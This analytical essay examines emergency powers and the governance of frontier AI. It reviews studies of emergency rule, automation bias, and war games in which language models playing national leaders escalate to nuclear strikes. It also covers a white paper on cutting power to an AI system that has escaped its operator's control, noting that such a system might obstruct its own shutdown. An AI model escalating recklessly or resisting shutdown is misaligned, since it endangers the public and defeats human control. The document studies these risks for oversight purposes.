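If deference works as its defenders expect, governments with stronger emergency powers should be better at saving lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested this using floods, earthquakes, epidemics and other natural disasters. They chose these events because governments do not cause them in order to gain power.

The two economists collected up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Each observation covers one country in a year when a disaster affected at least one in a thousand of its people. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the powers it gives the executive in an emergency, such as dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, or seizing property and censoring the media. A separate score measured how easily a government can declare an emergency. They then estimated how deaths varied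 with the scores, controlling for population, income, form of government, region, the number of people affected and deaths in the previous year.

More people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. The estimated coefficient was 0.807 on the logarithm of deaths, so a country with the maximum score would have about 2.2 times as many deaths as an otherwise similar country with a score of zero. The standard error implies a range from roughly 25 percent more deaths to four times as many. Few countries differ that much, but a difference of a third of the scale, about what one full power adds, corresponds to 31 percent more deaths. The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference.

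Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that leaders use the extra powers for their own purposes. That explanation is harder to accept because the pattern was the same whether or not a government declared an emergency. If abuse of emergency powers caused the deaths, the effect should be larger when leaders can lawfully use those powers. The estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise, however, so the data might miss a real effect. It is also possible that the deaths have another cause, since a country where generals or a dominant president wrote the constitution may also have corrupt building inspectors and poor hospitals.

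The authors checked whether countries with frequent disasters write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions, and found almost no connection. That makes reverse causation less likely, but bad government could still cause both strong powers and high death tolls. Their control for disaster severity is also weak. They estimate that a disaster affecting twice as many people kills only about 6 percent more, so the number affected evidently misses much of what makes a disaster deadly. A later book chapter, *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2024), reports the same finding, but independent researchers would need to test it with other data.

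The study is stronger evidence against a confident claim that emergency powers save lives than for the claim that they cause deaths. It covers two decades of disasters in 122 countries, so a large benefit should have been visible.

### Do democracies decline under emergency rule?

Posner and Vermeule also doubt that emergency measures tend to become permanent. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The revised edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 percent.

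*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) describes how two political scientists measured democratic decline using ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which asks more than 3,000 experts to score countries' political institutions. The researchers matched the 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown in the ratings with records of declared emergencies, and accounted for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

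These percentages are relative. If a democracy had a 3 percent chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75 percent increase would raise that chance to just over 5 percent, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline. But a decline can have severe consequences. After Turkey's failed 2016 coup, President Recep Tayyip Erdogan used emergency decrees while his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs.

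But the coup attempt itself might have damaged Turkish democracy even without an emergency decree. A revolt or a wave of terrorism can frighten voters, strengthen the security services and lead the government to declare an emergency, all in the same year. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this problem by comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a disease and also make it worse. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2018) found that governments were more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis, and an economic crisis can weaken a democracy by itself. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by building up the state's repressive apparatus and corroding politics, rather than through emergency powers.

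Measurement is also a problem, because experts who know that a government has declared an emergency may score its institutions lower for that reason, even if little has changed in practice.

Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* compared emergencies by cause in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democracy declined after emergencies over human-caused domestic events, but not after natural disasters. Leaders may find it easier to abuse an emergency when they can blame an internal enemy. It is equally possible that the turmoil itself damaged democracy, since emergency powers apparently did no damage after natural disasters. Peltz also found less abuse in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government. Posner and Vermeule would want these institutions to defer to the government in an emergency.

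Leaders sometimes ignore the legal limits. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali identified 115 of 853 declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocrats broke the rules more often than democratic governments, and political turmoil led to more violations than natural disasters did.

### Evidence from the pandemic

Covid-19 allowed a better comparison because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's states, had declared an emergency. In *This time is different*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) tracked the declarations day by day and found that governments that stood to gain more power from declaring an emergency were much more likely to do so.

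The paper concludes that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant", but its own estimates contradict this. Governments became more likely to declare an emergency as infections rose, and the relationship was statistically strong. Both the danger and the prospect of more power seem to have influenced their decisions.

They also argue that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. They counted 132 events, such as arrests of journalists and new laws against "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were not significantly more likely to take these actions. Among autocracies, 52 percent of those with generous emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16 percent of those with few. Democracies showed no clear difference.

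Other researchers draw more hopeful conclusions. Bjørnskov and Voigt cite the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, who found that courts, legislatures and regional governments did much to restrain leaders during the pandemic, but reply that the many lawsuits also show how often leaders tried to exceed their powers. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) studied derogations, which are formal notices that a government is temporarily suspending some of its duties under a human rights treaty. Governments that were already weakening democracy issued more of them, but the notices had mitigating effects once issued. Requiring governments to state publicly which rules they are suspending may therefore do some good even when their motives are poor.

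In *Worth the sacrifice*, Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues (2020) compared violations of democratic standards with public health results and concluded that violations "in the name of human life" lacked empirical merit. This supports Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding on disasters, but the study covered only the first months of a pandemic, and countries counted deaths differently.

Leaders have also failed by doing too little in a crisis. The legal scholars David Pozen and Kim Scheppele call this "executive underreach" and cite Presidents Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro in 2020. Deferring to a leader does not help the public if the leader does not want to act.

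### Applying the evidence to AI systems

No country in these data had a frontier model. The studies measured general emergency rule, which affects courts, newspapers and the right to protest, and they mostly used death counts or yearly democracy ratings. They therefore cannot show whether a government prevents any harm by getting an AI system working two hours earlier.

The power to seize property is the emergency power closest to commandeering chips. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested it together with censorship in their study of disasters and found no clear effect on deaths. The power to suspend basic rights produced most of their result. The study is therefore not evidence that giving the government priority access to computing capacity in an emergency increases deaths. The study is more relevant to an order that removes a model's limits on surveillance, because such an order can affect basic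 rights even if nobody formally suspends them.

The pandemic results are more useful for understanding leaders' motives. If leaders declare emergencies more readily when they gain more from them, a law that adds control of frontier models to a leader's emergency powers gives the leader another reason to declare an emergency. We can only guess how strong that reason would be. A legislature could weaken it by limiting the power to a narrow type of event, such as an attack on the power grid, and by setting a separate deadline for the power to expire.

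A leader who faces a deadline under one law may use another law instead. In the spring of 2020, 79 percent of democracies whose leaders had little power to rule by decree declared an emergency. Where leaders had broad decree powers, the share was between 41 and 60 percent, and Bjørnskov and Voigt infer that some governments used decrees instead. The Trump administration used or threatened to use several laws against Anthropic in 2026. Ackerman's rule would not have applied to any of these actions, because the president did not declare an emergency.

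## Experiments and war games on fast decisions

Legislators can decide in advance how long an emergency order lasts, but during an emergency a leader has to choose between issuing the order immediately and checking the warning first. The choice depends on how often such warnings are wrong, how much a check would reduce the risk of error, and how much harm each minute of delay would cause. The leader won't have exact figures, but even rough estimates can prevent some serious mistakes.

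### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a cyber agency receives 100,000 alerts, of which 100 are attacks and 99,900 are harmless. The agency runs each alert through a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of harmless alerts. The detector therefore raises 99 real alarms and 999 false ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so each alarm has about a 9 percent chance of being an attack.

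Even with 99 percent accuracy, the detector produces ten false alarms for every real one because it misjudges 1 percent of harmless alerts, which are far more common than attacks.

Suppose the agency runs each alarm through a second detector that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. It confirms 98 of the 99 real alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones. When both detectors agree, the chance of an attack is 98 in 108, or about 91 percent. If the second detector finds nothing, the chance falls back to 1 in 1,000.

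If both detectors rely on the same AI model and the same data, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes. If it always gives the same answer, the chance of an attack stays at 9 percent after it agrees. Even a small overlap makes the second alarm much weaker evidence. If a tenth of the first detector's false alarms come from a fault that both share, such as mistaking routine maintenance for an intrusion, the second detector confirms all 100 of those and another 9 by chance. The chance of an attack when both detectors sound an alarm is then 47 percent.

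| What the agency knows | Real attacks | False alarms or harmless alerts | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert, not yet tested | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| One alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| A second, independent detector agrees | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| A second, independent detector disagrees | 1 | 989 | 0.1% |
| The second detector agrees but shares a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 109 | 47% |
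| The second detector always copies the first | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The probability of an attack before the alarm matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If a blackout and other evidence have already raised that probability to 10 percent, a single alarm from the same detector raises it to 92 percent.

But even when the agency knows that the grid is under attack, it still has to work out which machines to disable. Suppose the grid companies have 10,000 computers and the intruders control 10 of them. A model as accurate as the detector would flag about 10 compromised machines and 100 healthy ones. If the agency lets the model disable every machine it flags, about nine in ten will be healthy, and the engineers may need some of those healthy machines to restore power.

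### How long to wait for a check

A leader should wait for a check as long as it prevents more expected harm than the delay causes. Suppose a wrong order would do 100 units of harm, and a check would cut the chance of error from 30 percent to 10 percent. The expected harm would fall from 30 units to 10. If each minute of delay does 1 unit of harm, the leader should be willing to wait up to 20 minutes, and a check that takes 5 minutes prevents 15 units of harm on balance. If the blackout does 4 units of harm a minute, the leader should wait no more than 5 minutes for the same check.

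Each further check is worthwhile only if its benefit outweighs the delay it adds. A check that would lower the chance of error from 10 percent to 8 percent is worth 2 units, or 2 minutes of delay at the original rate.

Orders that are easy to undo need less checking, because a mistake does less harm. If a wrong order would do 5 units of harm instead of 100, a check that justified a 20-minute delay justifies only one minute. In the 2 a.m. example, Company A can give its 30,000 idle chips to the agency immediately, because no customer loses anything. Stopping Company B's model needs a longer check, because a utility may be using it to plan the restart of its power stations.

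The calculation assumes that every minute of delay does the same harm. If the intruders are expected to wreck a transformer at 2.30, waiting does little harm until then and a great deal afterwards, so the agency should decide just before 2.30, after using most of the half hour. A check is useless if the leader will issue the order whatever the result. An official who wants to act at once can justify it by guessing that each minute of delay does great harm. Agencies could make this harder by estimating the harm from delay in likely emergencies in advance.

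### People who take advice from an AI

The second check is often a person who decides whether to believe the AI's answer. That person may accept the answer without enough checking (automation bias) or reject it even though it is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

People have died both after operators relied on faulty automation and after they rejected a correct computer identification. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries, whose operators tended to leave the automatic settings in place, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes rejected a correct computer identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

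*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how readily people take advice from an AI or a human analyst. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, China and Russia, had to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit and partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Whether the recommendation was correct was random.

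Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that people with a moderate background in AI would switch most often after its advice, 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had done well during practice also switched less. Switching was not always a mistake, because half the advice was meant to be right.

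The experiment provides less evidence about time pressure. Participants had 10 seconds in the first five rounds and 7 in the last five. They switched about 3 percentage points more often in the later rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the shorter time limit may have contributed little to the increase. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to measure the effect of time limits, because they considered it well established that hurried people rely more on automation.

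They defend using ordinary adults by pointing out that fairly junior military staff would identify aircraft. That is reasonable for an analyst in a duty room, but a head of government usually hears the AI's answer after advisers have discussed it, and will have to defend the decision in public.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets were also much more likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

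The researchers suggest that military training made the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common, so the cadets had more chances to see AI make mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds with an AI adviser. This probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant switched answers. Participants whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch, and the results seem to include them, since the number of rounds reported is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

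An analyst who tends to follow the AI is a poor second check. Suppose the second detector in the earlier calculation is a person who accepts 18 percent of the AI's false alarms, the rate at which the civilians followed wrong advice. When the person agrees with an alarm from the AI, the chance of an attack is 35 percent instead of 91. At the cadets' rate of 8 percent, it is 55 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because identifying aircraft is different from finding intruders, but they suggest that even fairly careful people can lose much of the benefit of a second opinion.

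Participants in both experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. The model may have more influence on an analyst who sees its conclusion first. An agency can copy the experiments by having the analyst read the records and write down a view before opening the model's answer. This is especially useful with a very good model. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more mistakes of this kind with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

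Military staff already use AI to speed up targeting. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used an AI system called Maven to get targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days. Earlier, 20 people in an Army corps had used Maven to match the work of an Iraq war targeting unit that needed more than 2,000. A smaller staff is faster but has fewer people who might notice an error.

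### Models that play national leaders

A leader may ask a model what to do as well as what is happening. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against each other or against copies of themselves. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

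GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with a deadline than in those without one. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other models, but it won six out of eight with one. Claude did worse in scenarios with a deadline, winning only two out of six games, compared with all six without one.

In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for most of the first 18 turns. On turn 19, with defeat approaching, it ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini had identified GPT-5.2's pattern of threatening more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional attack. In another game, Gemini warned that this pattern might conceal a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat.

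The deadline may not have caused the whole change. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a struggle for a government's survival, so GPT-5.2 may also have been reacting to the higher stakes. He argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier explanation. A stronger test would run the same scenario many times with a deadline and many times without one.

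The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. This may help explain why no model in Payne's 21 games chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. A model that conceded would have lost territory under the scoring, whereas a real leader might save a city by doing so. Without human players in the same game, it is hard to say how much of the aggression came from the models rather than the rules.

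In Payne's paper, models backed down 25 percent of the time after a rival's nuclear threats, signals or use of nuclear weapons, and 18 percent of the time after actual use alone. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) slightly simplified this result by reporting 25 percent as the rate after use.

Payne also added accidents to the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident was told. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, questions how Payne designed and interpreted this rule. The accidents could only make an action more aggressive, whereas a real failure might also stop a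 missile from launching. Even so, GPT-5.2 had already chosen to escalate most of the way to all-out war before the accidents happened.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from a Washington research institute and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test with far more answers. It presented eight models with 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying the country that the model was advising and some of the wording. Each model answered each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

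The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of these answers. In Payne's tournament, at least one side used them in 95 percent of games. Part of the gap exists because each game offered many chances to use them. Payne's games averaged 16 turns, or 32 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried a 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike, about 48 percent of games would include one. The scoring and the rivals' reactions may explain much of the rest. A model that looks safe when it answers a single question may therefore be less safe when it manages a crisis for a whole night.

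The same model often gave different advice when the researchers repeated a question. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. The researchers expected some variation because they used a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the order of the options. But a minister who asks once would not know whether asking again would have produced the opposite advice.

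An agency can therefore check a model's consistency by asking it the same question several times. If the answers conflict, the leader should not rely on any one of them. If they agree, the model may still be repeating the same mistake. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The wording affected some models more than others. The researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible. One version of these sentences raised the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 points for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no clear change. The country being advised had a larger effect than the wording. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent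 of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference need not be bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real adviser could suggest, such as asking for more information. When the researchers let models reject all the options in a small sample, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, often to combine two options or add a condition. The researchers also had no human answers for comparison, so they could not say whether experts would have been more consistent.

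### Human experts and earlier models

An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared the decisions of more than 100 national security experts with those of players simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, and the experts and simulated players agreed on about half of them.

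The researchers' instructions partly determined how aggressive the simulated players were. The results changed when the researchers asked the model to write a discussion between the players instead of stating the team's decision directly. These discussions contained little real argument, and telling the model about a player's background did not make it behave like someone with that background. A leader should therefore not treat a simulated debate as a substitute for calling people who may disagree.

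*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training by having them run invented countries. Most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) built on this design with more realistic conflicts.

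All of these models are now old, and even the ones Payne tested have successors, so the percentages cannot predict how a current model would behave. But researchers found the sensitivity to wording in both 2024 and 2026, with different models and methods. The language a model reasons in can have a similar effect. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An agency that plans to ask a model for advice should test the exact model and instructions it will use, and repeat the test after every update.

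None of these experiments put a head of government in command of a frontier model. The volunteers had only a few seconds to judge an aircraft and nothing serious to lose, while the models played without advisers who could object. Getting a president to take part in a long experiment would be difficult, but an agency could test the duty officers who would brief one. It could give them records of old break-ins and a model that is sometimes wrong, then vary how much time they have and whether they see the model's answer before judging for themselves. The results would show how often the officers catch a mistake and how long they take.

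## Studies of whether an emergency order could be carried out

Carrying out an order to stop an AI model means finding the machines that run it and switching them off. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether American officials could do this by cutting the electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law.

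They had in mind a system that has escaped the control of the firm using it. If a person is misusing a model, or the model has broken down, officials can order its owner to act. Company B in the 2 a.m. example is an easier case of this kind because it still controls its service.

### Six levels of response

The white paper ranks the possible responses in six levels. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

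| Level | Action | Who acts | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the firm that deploys the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from networks and cancellation of logins | The developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a complete list of the logins |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
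| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | The company that runs the data centre | The company refuses or does not answer, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled disconnection from networks | Network carriers, internet exchanges, owners of shared data centres | Officials must reach many private firms, under legal powers that are untested or poorly suited |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the machines running, or the system uses machines abroad |

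The first three levels depend on companies being willing and able to act. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its own models within hours of the government's letter, so officials never had to go further. A capable system might also obstruct its own shutdown, which Colgan and colleagues give as one reason not to rely on any single level.

In their main example, a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the adapted model or the hardware. No company in this example is in Anthropic's position. The system then breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. If an official calls the developer's chief executive, the chief executive cannot switch the system off. The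 firm can, but it may not believe that anything is wrong, and the data centre's owner may not know what its tenants are running.

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system because they expect officials to disregard legal obstacles in a catastrophe. Their conclusion therefore applies only to lawful orders. A president could send people to shut down a building without legal authority, much as Truman seized the steel mills. But an official who only suspects a mid-sized firm would probably want a judge's approval first, and the utility's lawyers would ask to see it.

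### Going to court

If the companies do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic way to shut a system down. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if immediate harm would otherwise result. The main delay comes earlier, while government lawyers work out which company to name, which law it is breaking and what evidence they can swear to.

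There is a precedent for stopping computers this way. In March 2011 Microsoft used a court order against Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent billions of spam messages, and federal marshals helped its staff seize the controlling servers from hosting companies in several American cities. The seizures were quick, but finding the servers had taken months of investigation, which an agency dealing with a blackout would have to do in a night.

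To cut a data centre's network connections, officials need the cooperation of every carrier that serves the building, because one missed line leaves the system online. If there are 12 carriers and officials have an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one to disconnect the building within an hour, they have a 54 percent chance of getting all 12 to do so. The law best suited to compelling the carriers is the wartime communications power of 1934, which applies to them only during a war or a threat of war.

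### Cutting the power

A utility can disconnect a building from the grid, but most large data centres have batteries and generators. Colgan and colleagues report two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. This is the white paper's firmest evidence because the events have already happened, whereas no court has yet been asked to stop an AI system that has escaped control. If Company B's data centre has fuel for 48 hours, cutting its grid power at 3 a.m. on Monday might stop nothing until Wednesday. To stop the machines sooner, somebody would have to enter the building and shut off the generators, so officials would need the cooperation of the company that had refused them at level 4.

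Two weeks before the white paper appeared, the government used those generators for the opposite purpose. On 12 October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed an emergency order that ran from 13 to 16 October. It covered the region served by PJM, the largest American grid operator, which has more than 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) presented the order as a way to reduce the risk of blackouts. Warm weather had raised demand while many power stations were closed for autumn maintenance. PJM expected to come within 900 megawatts of its minimum reserve on 14 October, according to Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026).

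The order let PJM direct "large-load customers" to use their backup power, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). PJM could do this only as a last resort before declaring the level of emergency that permits planned blackouts. Infobae reported that the order exempted backup generators at critical facilities, including hospitals, emergency call centres, water plants and national defence sites. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

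The government was able to change how a region's data centres get their electricity a day after a minister signed the October order. It could act that quickly because it dealt with a single grid operator that handles shortages routinely, and because the data centres could keep working. An order to stop an AI system would have to forbid the use of the generators that the October order relied on.

An order to cut power to a dangerous AI system would need either a bold reading of Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act or a different legal basis. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* explains that the section lets the Energy Department order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in an emergency, without notice or a hearing. The emergency can be a sudden rise in demand, a shortage, or "other causes". A government lawyer could argue that a dangerous AI system is one of those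 other causes, and that the power to direct deliveries includes the power to withhold them. A utility would have some reason to comply, since the section protects anyone who does, even if a court later overturns the order.

The federal appeals court in Washington made that argument harder to make in September 2026, when it rejected the Energy Department's broad reading of "emergency". The department had issued 21 emergency orders under section 202(c) between 1977 and 2024, and then 61 in about two years. One of them, issued in May 2025, required the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay available a week before it was due to close. The judges called section 202(c) a "limited backstop mechanism" and cancelled the order, as The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026) reported. The ruling came almost 16 months after the order, and the plant's owner put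 the net cost of complying at $259 million through June. The department issued another order for the plant in November.

On 9 October, federal regulators approved a PJM registry of customers that use at least 50 megawatts. It lists each site's location and electricity needs, which could help officials find a building they want to shut down. The regulators rejected a plan that would have let large customers connect to the grid sooner if they accepted power cuts ahead of emergencies, partly because it would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates," T&D World reported. Federal officials who want to disconnect one customer may therefore have to work through a state regulator or the local utility, whose rules differ from place to place.

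The registry would miss many important sites. Assuming each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 50 megawatts can power about 33,000 chips. A firm that rents 1,000 chips needs only 1.5 megawatts. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect.

### Taking over a laboratory

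A government that takes over an AI company gains control of its buildings and accounts, but it still has to get the staff to work. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of such a company, argues that a government could win every legal fight with a laboratory and still lose what it wanted. The essay assumes that the state can change any law that stands in its way and considers only whether the laboratory would keep producing leading models.

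Its main reason for doubt is tacit knowledge, or know-how that people haven't written down. Nobody has a reliable method for making a better model. Researchers often do not know why one training run succeeded and another disappointed, and the few people who can find out can easily move to a competitor. The government can copy the weights and the code and replace the chief executive, but, in jhallard's words, "you can't force a researcher to show up and sprint 80 hours a week."

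In the essay's hypothetical scenario, the government first gets an existing model without the company's contract limits, but within three months competitors have overtaken that model. The government then compels the company to train a version without refusals. The staff comply, but they work shorter hours and write more memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people resign within a month. Investors start to worry about political risk, and the company can no longer pay for the computing capacity it has promised to buy. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats, and more of the work becomes secret, which divides staff with clearances from those without. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

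Officials might find the slow work the hardest part to notice. A minister can see test scores and completed forms, but only a colleague is likely to know that an engineer would normally have finished in half the time.

jhallard also sets out ways for a government to keep people. It can subsidize pay, though many of the most important researchers are already rich. Many employees are on visas, so officials could speed up renewals at a cooperative company and slow them down elsewhere. That might persuade some people to stay and others to leave the country. American law gives a government much less power over employees than over their employer, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour. China could compel such employees to work under its mobilization law.

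The strongest reply is that laboratories are trying to automate their own research, and each success makes them less dependent on particular people. Government pressure can ruin a company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers by driving them away, but if 15 executives supervise mostly automated work, the government can manage the company much as it manages defence contractors. jhallard therefore thinks a patient government might eventually get control without driving anyone away, but does not claim to know how far automation will go.

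Los Alamos is a partial counterexample to the essay's pessimism. Under army control, it recruited many of the best physicists of the 1940s and built the first atomic bombs in about two years. Most of them wanted to be there because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Staff who resent a government takeover meant to remove a safeguard might work hard for the same government if it asked them to help restart the power grid.

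The essay also matters less for a short emergency than for a long one. It is about whether a company can keep producing leading models for months or years, but a crisis team may need an existing model for only three days. A small group of operators can keep the service running for that long, and the model will still be good enough at the end of the week. A takeover could therefore succeed in its first days, and the government could conclude that it had been right to try, before the people who would have built the next model resigned.

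### Who would decide in Washington

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. A few days earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" as the name for AI in general. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists as members Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, whose personnel office had blocked Claude in February. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

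Clayton's tasks include "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The news site Politico obtained the Force's charter. According to *The Task Force Is Real* (thewhiterabbitreport, 2026), the charter gives the group 120 days, with an option to extend, to report on risks, civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for models and excessive regulation. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

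These accounts describe no legal power that the Force has over a company. A president cannot give a task force authority he lacks, so its members can use only the powers of their own offices. Bessent's department administers sanctions, and Ferguson's commission can investigate companies. But the fastest orders of 2026 came from the commerce secretary in June and the energy secretary in October, and Fortune and Carter name neither as a member. In the 2 a.m. example, Clayton would probably be among the first to see the intelligence about the intruders, but he would then have to find a colleague who could sign an order.

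To get a court order, Clayton would turn to the Justice Department, which announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that two officials under Attorney General Todd Blanche would lead it. According to thewhiterabbitreport, the memorandum behind it, dated 13 October, makes the task force the department's main contact with Clayton's group and has it organize criminal and civil cases that involve AI. The memorandum also directs the task force to promote American dominance in AI, so its lawyers may hesitate to ask a judge to shut a system down.

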